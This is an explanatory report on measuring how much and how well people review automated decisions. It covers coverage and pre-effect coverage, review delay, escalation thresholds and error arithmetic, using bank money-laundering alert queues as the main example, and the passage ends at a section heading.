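# Measuring the Depth and Quality of Human Oversight of Automated Decisions

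## Human review of automated decisions: the basic arrangements and terms

Human oversight of automated decisions means having people check decisions that software makes or proposes, and change them where they are wrong. Public agencies use such software to judge benefit claims, banks to approve credit, employers to sift job applicants, and hospitals to suggest diagnoses. These organisations often say that a human reviews the output, and some laws require them to arrange this. Human review can range from studying each case for half an hour before the decision takes effect to signing a monthly summary of ten thousand cases that software settled weeks earlier.

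An automated decision need not involve AI. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, includes systems that run on fixed rules as well as those that learn from data. The EDPS does not class a system that only recommends as a decision-maker, but it advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to treat the system as if it were deciding alone. That rule is sensible for measurement too, so "automated decision" is best taken to mean a decision made by software, or a software recommendation that usually becomes the decision.

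### A queue of money-laundering alerts

Banks must monitor their customers' accounts for signs of money laundering and report suspicious activity. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which publishes the manual for US bank examiners, sets out the steps in *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* (BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act). Monitoring software raises an alert when a pattern of transactions matches a rule. One rule might flag a customer who repeatedly deposits about $3,000 in cash, totaling $30,000 within fifteen days. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and people who want to avoid that report split their cash into smaller deposits, but market traders also deposit small sums of cash because that is how they earn their money.

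An analyst has to work out which of these applies. She checks the account history, the bank's file on the customer's business and public sources such as news reports. Then she writes down her conclusion and either closes the alert or refers it to the person or committee that decides whether to file a suspicious activity report with the authorities.

Software can now do a good part of this work. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for spotting money mules (people who pass criminals' money through their own accounts) that ran for a month in live use. A language model (software that generates text) wrote the explanation attached to each alert, and three full-time analysts judged the alerts. They received 302 alerts a month, about a hundred each, compared with 211 under the older rule-based system. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes a design in which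 the model does more. It recommends what to do with the alert, cites its evidence and lists the missing facts that would change the recommendation, while investigators stay accountable for the outcome.

Software that can propose an outcome needs only a small technical change to record one, and once it can do so, the bank must choose when a person gets involved. The choice matters most for closures, because a wrongly closed alert ends the case unless a reviewer intervenes, while a wrongly referred alert is still checked by someone else before a report goes out.

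### Four places to put the reviewer

In August 2026, Prove AI, a software vendor, used the same kind of queue to distinguish four arrangements by when a person handles a case and how many cases they handle.

Under pre-approval, no decision takes effect until a person accepts it. The software gathers the customer's history, earlier alerts and details of whoever sent or received the money, drafts a narrative and proposes to close or refer. The alert stays open while an analyst reads it, and she can accept the proposal, rewrite it, reverse it or look for more evidence. She can change any part of the decision, but not the deposits, which usually went through before the alert existed. Software shortens the gathering, but the analyst must still take the time to judge each alert. If gathering had filled sixty per cent of her day, a figure that Prove AI uses for illustration, removing all of it would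 let her handle at most two and a half times as many alerts.

Under exception escalation, the analyst never sees most alerts. The software scores every alert, closes those that fall below a risk threshold and sends her the rest. She has the same powers over the alerts she receives as under pre-approval, and uses them before anything takes effect, but she has no power over the alerts the software closes. Her oversight therefore depends heavily on the score and on the threshold, which people at the bank set and can change. The EDPS lists as a mistaken assumption the belief that a system will hand control to a person whenever it meets an unusual case, because the system may lack a mechanism for doing so or may not detect that the case is unusual. For example, a launderer whose deposits look exactly like a market trader's gets a low score, and the software closes the alert.

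In sampling review, the software settles every alert itself. A quality-control analyst later examines a sample, perhaps forty of a month's thousand alerts, after the closures have taken effect. She can reopen a wrong closure in her sample and refer it late, but she cannot directly repair any outside it. Her findings may still lead the bank to change a rule or threshold so that the software stops making the same mistake. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of correction systemic oversight and contrasts it with real-time oversight, in which a person halts or alters a single output before it does harm.

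Post-hoc review also takes place after decisions are made, but it nominally covers all of them. The software settles all the month's alerts, and at the end of the month a manager signs off the batch or a summary of it. She can question a figure, reopen an alert, demand a change to the rules or withhold her signature, but she cannot authorise decisions that took effect weeks earlier. Late review can also delay reports of suspicious activity. A US bank generally has thirty days to file a report, and according to the FFIEC that period starts when the bank knows of, or has reason to suspect, reportable activity, which may be well after the software raised the alert. If an alert is wrongly closed, the period may therefore not start until somebody reopens it, and the customer can keep depositing cash in the meantime.

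The EDPS holds that a reviewer can do the most good before a decision takes effect, and for a single case that is plainly right. Later review can reveal patterns across cases. Someone who looks across a month of closed alerts may notice that the same three companies keep receiving the money, which an analyst working through alerts one at a time could easily miss. A bank can combine arrangements, for instance by escalating alerts with high scores and sampling the closed ones.

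### What "human in the loop" leaves open

A bank's documents might describe any of these queues as having a "human in the loop". *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) defines the term more strictly, reserving "human-in-the-loop" for a system that acts only with human approval. It calls a system "human-on-the-loop" if it acts by itself while a person can intervene, and "human-out-of-the-loop" if it is fully autonomous. It uses "human support" for a system that makes recommendations and leaves the decision to a person.

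These categories sort systems by who has authority. As Prove AI points out, only pre-approval meets the Centre's definition of human-in-the-loop. Even pre-approval is hard to classify, because an analyst who accepts a proposed closure could equally be deciding on a recommendation, which would make it human support. Prove AI classes both exception escalation and sampling review as human-on-the-loop, although the analyst sees open cases in the first and settled cases in the second. Specialists also use the terms differently. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of work on accountability for language models, uses "human-on-the-loop" for a supervisor who watches a system's aggregate behaviour, and treats escalation as a separate mechanism.

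Prove AI does not say how many firms use the label loosely, and it has a commercial interest in better records. But the label is ambiguous regardless of how many firms use it that way. A reader who sees it in a control document cannot tell how many decisions a person reviewed, how thoroughly, or how successfully.

Review coverage is the share of decisions in a period that a person reviewed. Pre-effect coverage is the share that a person reviewed before the decisions took effect, so it includes an analyst's advance approval but not a manager's monthly sign-off afterwards. Review depth is how much of the evidence and reasoning behind a decision the reviewer worked through. Review quality is how reliably the review tells wrong decisions from right ones and gets the wrong ones changed.

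Coverage, depth and quality can vary independently. One bank might have an analyst review every alert but allow her only a minute for each, while another might examine forty alerts a month carefully and leave the rest unreviewed. Depth does not guarantee quality. An analyst may read an entire account history and still not recognise a laundering technique she has never seen, or she may recognise it but have a manager who will not let her overrule the software. A quick look is sometimes enough to catch an error, such as a narrative that names the wrong customer.

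### Three ways to review one alert

Suppose the alert about the $3,000 cash deposits reaches an analyst under pre-approval. The customer runs a food stall. According to the draft narrative, the cash is the stall's takings and the amounts fit the customer's declared turnover, so the software proposes closing the alert. Every statement in the draft is accurate, but the draft omits that within a day of each deposit, the money went to an account in another name that had been opened the month before.

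The analyst can investigate the alert from scratch. She opens the account, the customer file and the earlier alerts, forms her own view and compares it with the draft. She will see the outgoing transfers because they appear on the account, but that doesn't determine how she will interpret them.

She can instead read the software's draft for mistakes, checking whether the deposits add up, whether this is the right customer, and whether the declared turnover matches the file. She is likely to catch false statements this way but unlikely to notice that the transfers were left out, because nothing in the draft would prompt her to look for them.

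Or she can read the draft and accept it if nothing seems odd. She would still stop at a garbled narrative or an absurd conclusion, but not at the stallholder's alert.

The bank's system stores much the same record each time the reviewer approves a draft: her name, the time and perhaps a comment. As Prove AI observes, the approval looks the same whether she spent twenty minutes checking or twenty seconds. A bank could log which files she opened and for how long, but the approval itself does not show this. The outcome shows that she found something to object to, rightly or wrongly, only when she rejects a draft.

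Reworking every alert from scratch uses up much of the time that the bank bought the software to save. A bank can still choose to pay for this, as it did when analysts worked every alert by hand, so Prove AI goes too far in concluding that pre-approval is a meaningful control only where checking a decision takes little effort compared with producing it. But a reviewer who has a long queue and has just read a run of fluent, correct drafts has a strong reason to agree with the next one. Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish substantive review, in which a person actively questions the evidence and the reasoning, from "ceremonial" sign-off. They report repeated warnings in the literature that substantive review becomes ceremonial when reviewers have too much to do or the output reads too smoothly.

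### Automation bias, meaningful oversight and ground truth

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than the evidence calls for. In the extreme case, a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. The EDPS argues that such a decision is in effect automated, regardless of who signs it. Light checking is not automation bias when the evidence justifies it, so an analyst who skims a type of alert that the software has a long record of getting right may be spending her time well. Many bad approvals also have other causes. An analyst may see the problem and approve anyway because her manager counts closed alerts, or because she fears the consequences of overruling the software if it later proves right. Teaching her about automation bias would not fix either problem.

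The damage done by uncritical acceptance depends on the base error rate, the share of the system's decisions that are wrong before any review. If one draft in ten is wrong, an analyst who approves every draft unread is right nine times in ten, so her results look respectable even though she contributed nothing to them.

The EDPS describes useful human oversight as "meaningful" and "effective". Oversight is "meaningful" when a person with the power and position to monitor the system in substance is actively involved and improves the quality of its decisions, so that the oversight is not merely formal or symbolic. It is "effective" when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, above all by preventing or reducing harm, but also by making decisions fairer, more reliable and more accountable. The EDPS offers these as working definitions, not legal interpretations.

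Definitions of "meaningful" and "effective" oversight overlap, since both mention better decisions, but "meaningful" emphasizes what the reviewer can do and does, while "effective" emphasizes the results. An analyst with time, access to the files and authority to overrule the software may work conscientiously and still miss most of the wrong closures. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by its results, specifically how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. The EDPS also adopts four conditions that it calls necessary for effective oversight: the reviewer needs a means of intervening, the relevant information, real freedom to overrule the system, and intentions that fit the role. A bank can verify most of these by inspecting its own procedures. Meeting them makes good review possible, but it does not show how many wrong closures the analysts caught.

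Counting wrongly closed alerts requires ground truth, which is the correct answer for each case, as far as anyone can establish it. Both the software and the reviewer can be marked against it. Ground truth is hard to establish for money-laundering alerts. The bank will often never learn whether a customer was laundering money, because confirming the crime is the job of law enforcement and the bank has no duty to do it. Customer complaints don't supply the answer either, because the bank is not allowed to tell customers that it has reported them. A fairer test is whether the evidence gave grounds for suspicion, because a referral can be right even if the customer turns out to be innocent. But the FFIEC calls the decision to file a report "an inherently subjective judgment", and two competent analysts may read the same account differently.

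A bank that wants to measure review quality therefore has to create reference answers to compare with its analysts' decisions. It can ask several experienced investigators to judge the same alert independently, or write a test case whose answer it knows in advance. If the investigators are wrong, the bank will penalize analysts who judged the alert correctly and credit those who made the same mistake as the investigators.

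## What review coverage measures and how it separates the arrangements

A bank needs reference answers to measure review quality, but it can measure coverage by counting. Review coverage and pre-effect coverage are both fractions of the decisions made in a period:

*Review coverage = decisions reviewed ÷ decisions made*

*Pre-effect coverage = decisions reviewed before taking effect ÷ decisions made*

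Review coverage and pre-effect coverage both range from 0 to 1. Pre-effect coverage cannot exceed review coverage, because a decision that someone reviewed before it took effect also counts as reviewed. The difference between them is the share of decisions that people reviewed only afterward.

In August 2026, a post on Prove AI's blog proposed the name "coverage ratio" for the first of these figures as a measure of human oversight of AI. According to the post, it was not a standard metric and no one was known to report it. Software engineers were already using the same arithmetic to calculate the share of code changes that a colleague had reviewed. Without a standard definition, two banks with identical records can arrive at very different figures.

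### Ten thousand decisions under four arrangements

Suppose a bank's software handles 10,000 alerts in a month. Under pre-approval, an analyst reviews them all. Under exception escalation, the software sends her 400. Under sampling review, a quality-control analyst checks 200 after they close. Under post-hoc review, a manager signs off on the whole batch.

| Arrangement | Decisions reviewed | Reviewed before effect | Review coverage | Pre-effect coverage |
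|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-approval | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Exception escalation | 400 | 400 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Sampling review | 200 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Post-hoc review | 10,000 (nominal) | 0 | 1.0 (nominal) | 0 |

Prove AI points out that a queue with coverage of 1.0 and a queue with coverage of 0.04 can have the same control description and the same signature. The ratio does not separate all four arrangements, although Prove AI claims it makes them trivial to tell apart. Pre-approval and batch sign-off both have coverage of 1.0. Pre-effect coverage separates these two, because the analyst in pre-approval could have stopped any of the 10,000 closures, while the manager in batch sign-off could have stopped none.

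The manager's coverage of 1.0 is nominal because her signature covers 10,000 alerts whether or not she read any of them. If she reviewed the whole batch, her actual coverage would be 1.0, but her pre-effect coverage would still be zero.

The second figure also separates the two middle rows, which have similar coverage (0.04 and 0.02). The analyst who received the escalated alerts could prevent a wrong outcome in any of the 400, while the quality-control analyst could only reopen cases. Neither figure shows how the bank chose the alerts. A rule picked the 400 because they looked risky, while a random sample of 200 would let the bank estimate how often the software errs in the rest of the queue.

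A bank should calculate pre-effect coverage from its timestamps rather than infer it from the name of the arrangement. Prove AI's posts, for example, differ on when sampled decisions are checked. The first places the check after the system has recorded its decision, while a later one describes a person checking a sampled invoice during processing, before anyone relies on it. If the bank held its 200 sampled alerts open until the analyst had finished, both values in the third row would be 0.02.

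### The delay between first use and review

Pre-effect coverage is zero whether the review happens the next morning or the next quarter. Prove AI argues that coverage "needs a clock attached" when review follows use, and illustrates this with asset prices. An investment firm that cannot price a private holding buys a valuation from an outside specialist, whose process may rely partly on AI. The price goes into the firm's ledger, then into the net asset value (what the fund's holdings are worth after its debts), and then into investor reports and fee calculations. Two firms might each check every valuation they buy, one before the price enters the accounts and the other in the quarter after the price has been used to set fees.

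The missing number is the delay, the time from the first use of a decision to its review. Prove AI suggests reporting the median. The median can be short even when many reviews come late. If people review 6,000 decisions after two days and 4,000 after sixty, the median is two days. It is therefore worth giving a second figure, such as the delay within which reviewers had dealt with nine decisions in ten. Delay figures only make sense alongside coverage, because decisions that nobody reviews drop out of the calculation. A bank that checks 200 alerts promptly and ignores the other 9,800 will report a short median.

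Waiting makes review harder. To check an old valuation, a reviewer has to rebuild what the specialist knew on the day, including the market data, the comparable assets and the version of the pricing model, and some of that may no longer exist. The number also becomes harder to change. A price is easy to correct while it is still in the specialist's file, but once the firm has published it and charged fees on it, a correction means a restatement and awkward conversations with investors. Prove AI argues that the reviewer then stops asking whether the method was sound and starts asking whether the number is wrong enough to be worth correcting. This argument is based on incentives, with no data on what reviewers do. It is plausible for published accounts, and probably weaker for a closed money-laundering alert, which a bank can reopen without telling anyone outside.

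Someone also has to decide when a decision "takes effect". A valuation could take effect when it is entered in the ledger or when the report is published, and a check made between the two would be late under the first definition but early under the second. For an alert, the natural choice is when the software records the closure, because nobody will normally look at the alert again after that.

### What counts as a review

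Prove AI defines its ratio by the items that a person "actually reviewed", but later in the same post asks what fraction a person "laid eyes on", which can be a different number. A case-management system can usually count reviewed decisions in three ways. A decision is *listed* if it appeared in a batch or summary that a reviewer signed, *opened* if a reviewer opened its record, and *decided* if a reviewer entered a verdict on it.

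If the manager who signs off 10,000 listed alerts opened 300 of them and entered a verdict on 120, coverage is 1.0 counting alerts listed, 0.03 counting alerts opened, and 0.012 counting verdicts entered. The bank could truthfully report any of these figures as "reviewed".

Counting verdicts can exaggerate how many decisions people reviewed, because many systems let a reviewer tick fifty proposals in a list and accept them together. The log then shows fifty verdicts and no opened records. A reasonable rule is to count a decision as reviewed only if the same person opened the record and then entered a verdict on that case alone. If two analysts examine the same alert, they have reviewed one decision, and a bank that counts their work twice will overstate its coverage.

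Even this rule measures only whether a review took place, and reviewers who satisfy it on every case can still miss most of the errors.

### Which decisions go in the denominator

For every transaction, monitoring software decides whether to raise an alert. Suppose that two million transactions produce 10,000 alerts and analysts review all of them. Coverage is 1.0 measured against alerts and 0.005 measured against transactions. Both figures are correct, but the first covers only how the bank handles its alerts. The second also counts the transactions that the software didn't flag, which nobody reviewed and which would include any laundering that the software missed. A bank that publishes either figure should state whether it is a share of alerts or of transactions.

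Dividing by the number of escalated cases is less defensible. Analysts who review all 400 escalated alerts have reviewed "100 per cent of exceptions", and a reader of a control report could easily mistake that for coverage of the whole queue, which is 4 per cent.

The numerator and denominator must also refer to the same decisions. Coverage for September is better measured as the share of that month's decisions that a person eventually reviewed. This share can rise for months as late reviews come in, so it needs a cut-off date. Pre-effect coverage stops changing once all of September's decisions have taken effect. The monthly dashboard shows how many reviews analysts completed in September and how many decisions the software made, but dividing the first number by the second can count reviews of earlier decisions. If analysts clear a backlog and complete 12,000 reviews while the software makes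 only 8,000 decisions, the result is 1.5.

Some approval systems carry out a proposal automatically if nobody responds within a set number of days. An alert that closes this way is an unreviewed decision and belongs in the denominator of review coverage, even if it sat in a queue called "awaiting approval".

### Coverage by stratum

Average coverage across the whole queue can misrepresent every part of it. Dividing the decisions into strata, or groups that differ in risk or kind, and calculating coverage for each one addresses this problem.

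Money-laundering alerts divide naturally into proposed closures and proposed referrals. Suppose the software proposes 500 referrals and 9,500 closures in a month, and analysts review all the referrals and one in a hundred closures, which is 95. Overall coverage is 595 ÷ 10,000, or about 0.06. Coverage of closures is 0.01, and unreviewed mistakes do the most harm in closures.

The average can also change when nobody has changed how they work. Suppose the next month brings 1,000 referrals and 9,000 closures, and analysts again review every referral and one closure in a hundred. They have now reviewed 1,090 of 10,000 decisions, so overall coverage has nearly doubled to about 0.11, even though a closure is no more likely to be reviewed than before.

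A bank can also group its decisions in many other ways, such as by customer type, the size of the sums involved, or the version of the software that made the decision. If the groups are very narrow, each contains only a handful of cases, and a single additional review can change the coverage figure substantially. It makes sense to choose the groups before seeing the results, starting with those where a mistake would do the most harm, because a bank that chooses them afterwards can usually find a grouping that makes its coverage look better.

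### A threshold can move without anyone rewriting the policy

Under exception escalation, coverage depends on the escalation threshold. Suppose the software gives each alert a risk score from 0 to 100 and escalates those that score 70 or more. In a month of 10,000 alerts, 400 reach the threshold, so coverage is 0.04. The team falls behind, and someone raises the threshold to 80. Only 150 alerts now qualify, coverage drops to 0.015, and the software closes 250 alerts that an analyst would have read under the old threshold.

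When a change to the alert threshold reduces review coverage, a bank can keep describing the control in the same words: analysts review high-risk alerts, and a human is in the loop. Prove AI observes that a change to policy would require a memo, but the same change made through settings requires nothing. Banks with strict change control may well require a memo for both. A reader who has only the description cannot tell what the threshold is, but a dated record of coverage would show the drop immediately.

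Coverage can vary just as much when the threshold stays the same. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used the language model GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions to the UK Prime Minister into 21 policy topics. Yorke compared eight configurations, which differed, for example, in whether the instructions included worked examples and whether the model wrote out its reasoning first. Each output had a score based on the probability the model assigned to a topic code, and Yorke counted how many outputs would go to a human reviewer if every score below 0.99 were flagged. The share ranged from 0.9 to 41.0 per cent across the configurations, while accuracy, judged against topics assigned by human coders, ranged only from 68.2 to 70.3 per cent.

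Some of that spread may come from the way Yorke extracted the score. When the model writes reasoning before its answer, the procedure can pick up a probability from before the final answer, so the score does not always belong to the topic the model chose. The routing was also hypothetical, and no reviewers took part. These are good reasons not to treat the scores as a measure of the model's confidence. The warning about thresholds still holds, because an organisation that bases its escalation rule on a score like this has the same problem, and an engineer who rewrites the instructions could change its coverage by a large factor without changing the threshold.

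### Why a falling escalation rate is ambiguous

The escalation rate is the share of decisions that the rule sends to a person. It equals review coverage if analysts work every case they receive. Managers tend to welcome a fall in this rate, and sometimes they are right to, because the software may have become better at resolving cases that once needed a person.

The other possibility is that the cases have changed while the rule has stayed the same. Prove AI illustrates this with account reconciliation, the task of checking that two sets of financial records agree. Software clears the entries that match and escalates the rest. The matching rules were written for the business as it was, often with limits based on how many exceptions the staff could handle. Then the company buys another firm with different bookkeeping practices, a payment network starts filling in a reference field differently,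 or a new product creates a type of transaction that no rule was written for. Some entries with new kinds of problems still satisfy the old rules, so the software clears them.

The dashboard looks much the same under either explanation. Fewer cases escalate, the software matches more entries by itself, and analysts finish sooner. The number of later corrections may also stay flat, but Prove AI considers this the weakest sign that no errors are being missed, since errors in reconciled accounts can take a long and unpredictable time to surface.

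To tell the explanations apart, an organisation has to look at the decisions it did not escalate. The direct way is to have experienced staff rework a sample of cleared cases as if the software had escalated them. This takes a lot of staff time and draws the best people away from cases that are known to need them. An easier check is to track what kinds of case escalate. If the business has taken on new products and the exceptions still come from the same few rules, the rules are probably out of date. This check can only hint at a problem without measuring it, but it uses data the organisation already holds.

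It is unclear how many firms would notice. Prove AI cites a 2026 KPMG survey of just over a thousand senior finance leaders, which found that 29 per cent formally track where AI adoption fails. Tracking failed adoption is broader than checking cleared cases, so the figure is only a loose guide.

Yorke's counts illustrate the risk of missed exceptions. The eight configurations disagreed on the topic of 24.3 per cent of the questions. Such disagreement is a natural trigger for escalation, although Yorke used it only to filter the results. A rule that escalated every disputed question would have sent about 290 questions to a reviewer. On another 191 questions, all eight configurations agreed on a topic that differed from the human coding. The rule would have escalated none of these, although they made up slightly more than half of the main configuration's errors.

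### Authority, approval gates and coverage

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's taxonomy sorts the same arrangements by who has authority to act, and its categories do not match the coverage figures. Prove AI classes batch sign-off as human-out-of-the-loop with a review attached, although its nominal coverage is 1.0. Human-in-the-loop and human support are separate categories, but a person can review every decision before it takes effect in both, so both have a coverage of 1.0.

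Exception escalation fits the taxonomy awkwardly because authority differs within the queue. The analyst decides the 400 escalated alerts. The other 9,600 are "human-on-the-loop" only if somebody can intervene in them, and if nobody watches them, they are out of the loop in practice. A full description therefore needs to cover both the reviewer's authority, meaning what she could do about a wrong decision, and her coverage, meaning how many decisions she had the chance to act on.

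The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey offers some evidence on how the financial industry distributes authority, but less than its size suggests. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the survey gathered answers from 628 organisations operating across 151 jurisdictions: 203 fintechs (younger, digital-first financial firms), 149 traditional financial institutions, 146 AI vendors and 130 regulators and central banks. Organisations volunteered to take part and reported on themselves, and the Centre warns that those more engaged with AI may have been more likely to respond.

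When asked for the highest level of autonomy their products allow, 21 per cent of 143 vendors chose human support, 29 per cent human-in-the-loop, 26 per cent human-on-the-loop and 24 per cent human-out-of-the-loop. Products built for finance tended to allow more autonomy, with 36 of the 60 vendors in that group choosing one of the last two levels, compared with 36 of the other 83. These figures do not show what share of financial decisions software makes alone, because a bank can buy a product capable of running unattended and still require an analyst to approve everything it does. Each vendor also counts equally, so a product that handles ten cases a day has the same weight as one that handles a million.

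The financial firms' own answers cover other aspects of oversight, and none of the figures can be converted into a share of decisions reviewed. Of 263 firms, 171 said that they did not monitor their AI models for bias or discrimination, but such monitoring checks a model as a whole. Loss of human oversight was among the leading systemic risks for 55 per cent of industry respondents, 51 per cent of vendors and 42 per cent of regulators, but these figures record what people worry about. Regulators may not know the share of decisions reviewed either, since only 24 per cent of those surveyed collect data on how widely the industry has adopted AI.

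"Approval Gate Coverage" could be confused with review coverage because of its name. It comes from LatticeFlow AI's *Human Approval for High-Risk Actions*, which describes a test for AI applications that can act by themselves, for instance by moving money. The operator lists the actions it considers high-risk and describes the application's tools. A second AI model then checks whether the description includes an approval gate for each listed action, a step at which the application must wait for a person. Each action scores 1 if it has a gate and 0 if it does not, and Approval Gate Coverage is the average of these scores.

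LatticeFlow AI gives the example of a financial assistant that needs a manager's approval to close accounts but can send wire transfers freely. Its gate score is 0.5 under the stated formula, though the example shows 0.0. If the assistant closes 100 accounts and sends 9,900 transfers in a month, and the manager studies every closure, pre-effect coverage is still only 0.01. The two measures differ because the gate score counts types of action, not how often each occurs.

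The score also depends on which actions the operator lists. In another of LatticeFlow AI's examples, the operator lists only wire transfers, which have a gate, and omits account closures, which do not. The application scores 1.0, and the checking model can only add a note suggesting that closures belong on the list.

A gate check is still useful before launch, when there are no decisions to count, because a missing gate lets an action go ahead without review. After launch, the operator can count how many actions stopped at each gate and how many of those a person opened and decided.

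## Why complete coverage can leave most errors in place

Review removes an error only if a person sees the decision, recognises that it is wrong and gets it changed. Reviewers can also create errors by overturning correct decisions. A bank that counts both effects can find that its analysts reviewed every alert but left more wrong decisions than the software made.

### Counting the errors that remain

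Take yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to close an alert or refer it. Reversing a wrong decision makes it right, and reversing a right decision makes it wrong. The calculation needs these quantities:

- *N*, the number of decisions the software makes
- *e*, the base error rate
- *w*, the share of the wrong decisions that someone reviews
- *r*, the share of the right decisions that someone reviews
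- *d*, the catch rate, or the share of the wrong decisions put before reviewers that they identify as wrong
- *k*, the correction rate, or the share of those identified errors that the organisation puts right
- *f*, the false-override rate, or the share of the right decisions put before reviewers that they wrongly reject

The software starts with N·e wrong decisions. Review removes N·e·w·d·k of them and adds N·(1 − e)·r·f new ones, so:

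*Errors remaining = N × [e·(1 − w·d·k) + (1 − e)·r·f]*

In the same notation, review coverage is e·w + (1 − e)·r. Since most decisions are right, coverage mainly measures what share of the right decisions someone reviewed. If 2 per cent of decisions are wrong, a bank that reviewed every right decision and none of the wrong ones would report coverage of 0.98.

Suppose the software decides 10,000 alerts in a month and gets 200 of them wrong. Every objection takes effect, so k is 1, and f is 1 per cent. Analysts review all 10,000 alerts with a catch rate of 20 per cent. They catch 40 errors, but they also overturn 1 per cent of the 9,800 right decisions, which adds 98 errors. That leaves 258 wrong decisions, compared with 200 if nobody had reviewed the alerts.

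Now suppose the software escalates 1,000 alerts, including 120 of those it decided wrongly, and analysts catch 80 per cent of the errors they see. They catch 96 errors and wrongly overturn about 9 of the 880 correct decisions. About 113 errors remain, although coverage has fallen from 1.0 to 0.1.

The two cases differ both in which alerts the analysts see and in how well they judge them. The table varies these separately.

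| Alerts reviewed | Catch rate | Errors caught | Errors added | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| All 10,000 | 20% | 40 | 98 | 258 |
| All 10,000 | 80% | 160 | 98 | 138 |
| 1,000 escalated | 20% | 24 | 9 | 185 |
| 1,000 escalated | 80% | 96 | 9 | 113 |

Most of the improvement comes from the catch rate. At the same catch rate, escalation still leaves fewer errors than full coverage, because analysts review fewer right decisions and so overturn fewer of them. That advantage depends on f. If analysts never overturned a right decision, full coverage with a catch rate of 80 per cent would leave 40 errors and escalation would leave 104, because 80 wrong decisions would never reach an analyst.

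The arithmetic can't show that analysts given a tenth of the alerts would catch four times the share of the errors they see. More time per alert should help, but only experiments can show how much. The escalation rule also has to be good at selecting wrong alerts. A random 1,000 alerts would include about 20 wrong ones, and even analysts who caught 80 per cent of those would leave about 194 errors in place.

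Some evidence suggests that well-chosen partial review can match complete review, though it concerns which parts of a case to review rather than which cases. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, divided the assessment of scientific papers into ten aspects, such as novelty and clarity. Language models scored all ten, and the study tested which aspects a person should also judge. Across up to 3,408 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, human judgements on three well-chosen aspects predicted a paper's average review score about as well as human judgements on all ten. Choosing the aspects by importance alone did substantially worse. Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract the human judgements from finished reviews, so no reviewer did less work, and they expect the same selection rules to predict less accurately in real use.

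### When review adds more errors than it removes

At full coverage, w and r are both 1, and review reduces the number of errors only if:

*e·d·k > (1 − e)·f*

In the main example the left side is 0.004 and the right side is 0.0098, so analysts would have to catch 49 per cent of the errors to break even. The threshold is this high, even with a false-override rate of only 1 per cent, because the queue contains 49 right decisions for every wrong one.

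By the same condition, review improves the output only if the base error rate e exceeds f ÷ (d·k + f). For analysts who catch 20 per cent of errors and overturn 1 per cent of right decisions, that minimum is about 4.8 per cent, so they would improve the output of software that is wrong 10 per cent of the time but worsen the output of software that is wrong 2 per cent of the time. A bank that upgrades its software can therefore make a useful review harmful even if nothing about the analysts changes. In the escalated queue, where 12 per cent of the alerts are wrong, a catch rate above about 7 per cent is enough for review to improve the output.

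The condition is simple for an analyst who works each alert from scratch and substitutes her own answer. If she gets a share q of all alerts wrong, regardless of what the software decided, then d is 1 − q and f is q. Review helps only if q is smaller than e. An analyst who is right 97 per cent of the time would catch 194 of the 200 errors but overturn 294 right decisions, leaving 300 errors. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026), a formal model of organisations that combine people and AI agents, also finds that an independent human override helps only under certain conditions. The model treats human errors as independent of the agents' errors. In a real queue, the analyst may tend to get the same alerts wrong as the software, and then she would catch fewer than 194.

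The calculation so far weights every error equally. If leaving a wrong decision in place does more harm than overturning a right one, the left side of the condition should be multiplied by the ratio of the first harm to the second. In the main example, full review is worthwhile when that ratio exceeds 2.45. The ratio may well be that high for money-laundering closures, because a wrongly closed alert usually stays closed.

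Checking also costs money. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) includes this cost in its break-even rate, the share of wrong drafts above which review is worth doing. The reviewer was a language model that checked drafted briefs, and at the costs stated in its instructions, the break-even rate was 4.5 per cent.

### What the quantities assume

Measuring e, d and f requires knowing the correct answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), an analysis of the EU's AI law, gives an example from recruitment. A software provider sets minimum selection rates for minority groups as its fairness standard, and it is unclear whether the person overseeing the software at the employer must accept that standard. If she applies a stricter one and rejects a shortlist, the rejection counts as a catch under her standard but as a false override under the provider's.

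Using a single catch rate also assumes that all errors are equally hard to spot. When engineers improve a system, they may remove the obvious errors first. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) reports a similar pattern in face recognition. At stricter security settings, the software wrongly matched fewer pairs of faces, but reviewers became progressively worse at catching the remaining false matches. Better software may therefore lower both e and d, and each change makes it harder for review to break even.

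The formula also assumes that every false override takes effect. A manager who checks the analysts' objections could stop some false overrides, but she might also block valid ones, which would lower k. When there are more than two possible answers, a reviewer who recognises an error must also choose the right replacement. For example, a reviewer who rejects one of 21 policy topics has to choose from the other 20.

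### How many decisions reviewers flag

Reviewers flag some wrong decisions and some right ones. At full coverage, the share of reviewed decisions that they flag is:

*Flagged share = e·d + (1 − e)·f*

In the main example, the flagged share is 0.0138, or 138 alerts, and only 40 of those were wrong decisions. A second team could flag the same number with a catch rate of 60 per cent and a false-override rate of about 0.18 per cent. It would flag 120 wrong decisions and 18 right ones, leaving 98 errors instead of 258. A manager who knew only how many alerts each team flagged could not tell the two teams apart.

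When errors are rare, the flagged share is a poor measure of the catch rate. With e at 2 per cent and f at 1 per cent, analysts who catch no errors flag about 1 per cent of alerts, and analysts who catch every error flag about 3 per cent. If every flag leads to a change, the flagged share is the override rate. A rise in that rate could mean that the software is making more errors, that analysts are catching more of them, or that analysts are flagging more correct decisions.

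For an escalated queue, e in this formula is the error rate among the escalated alerts. The analysts in the main example flag about 105 of their 1,000 alerts, and 96 of those are wrong.

### Sensitivity and the threshold for objecting

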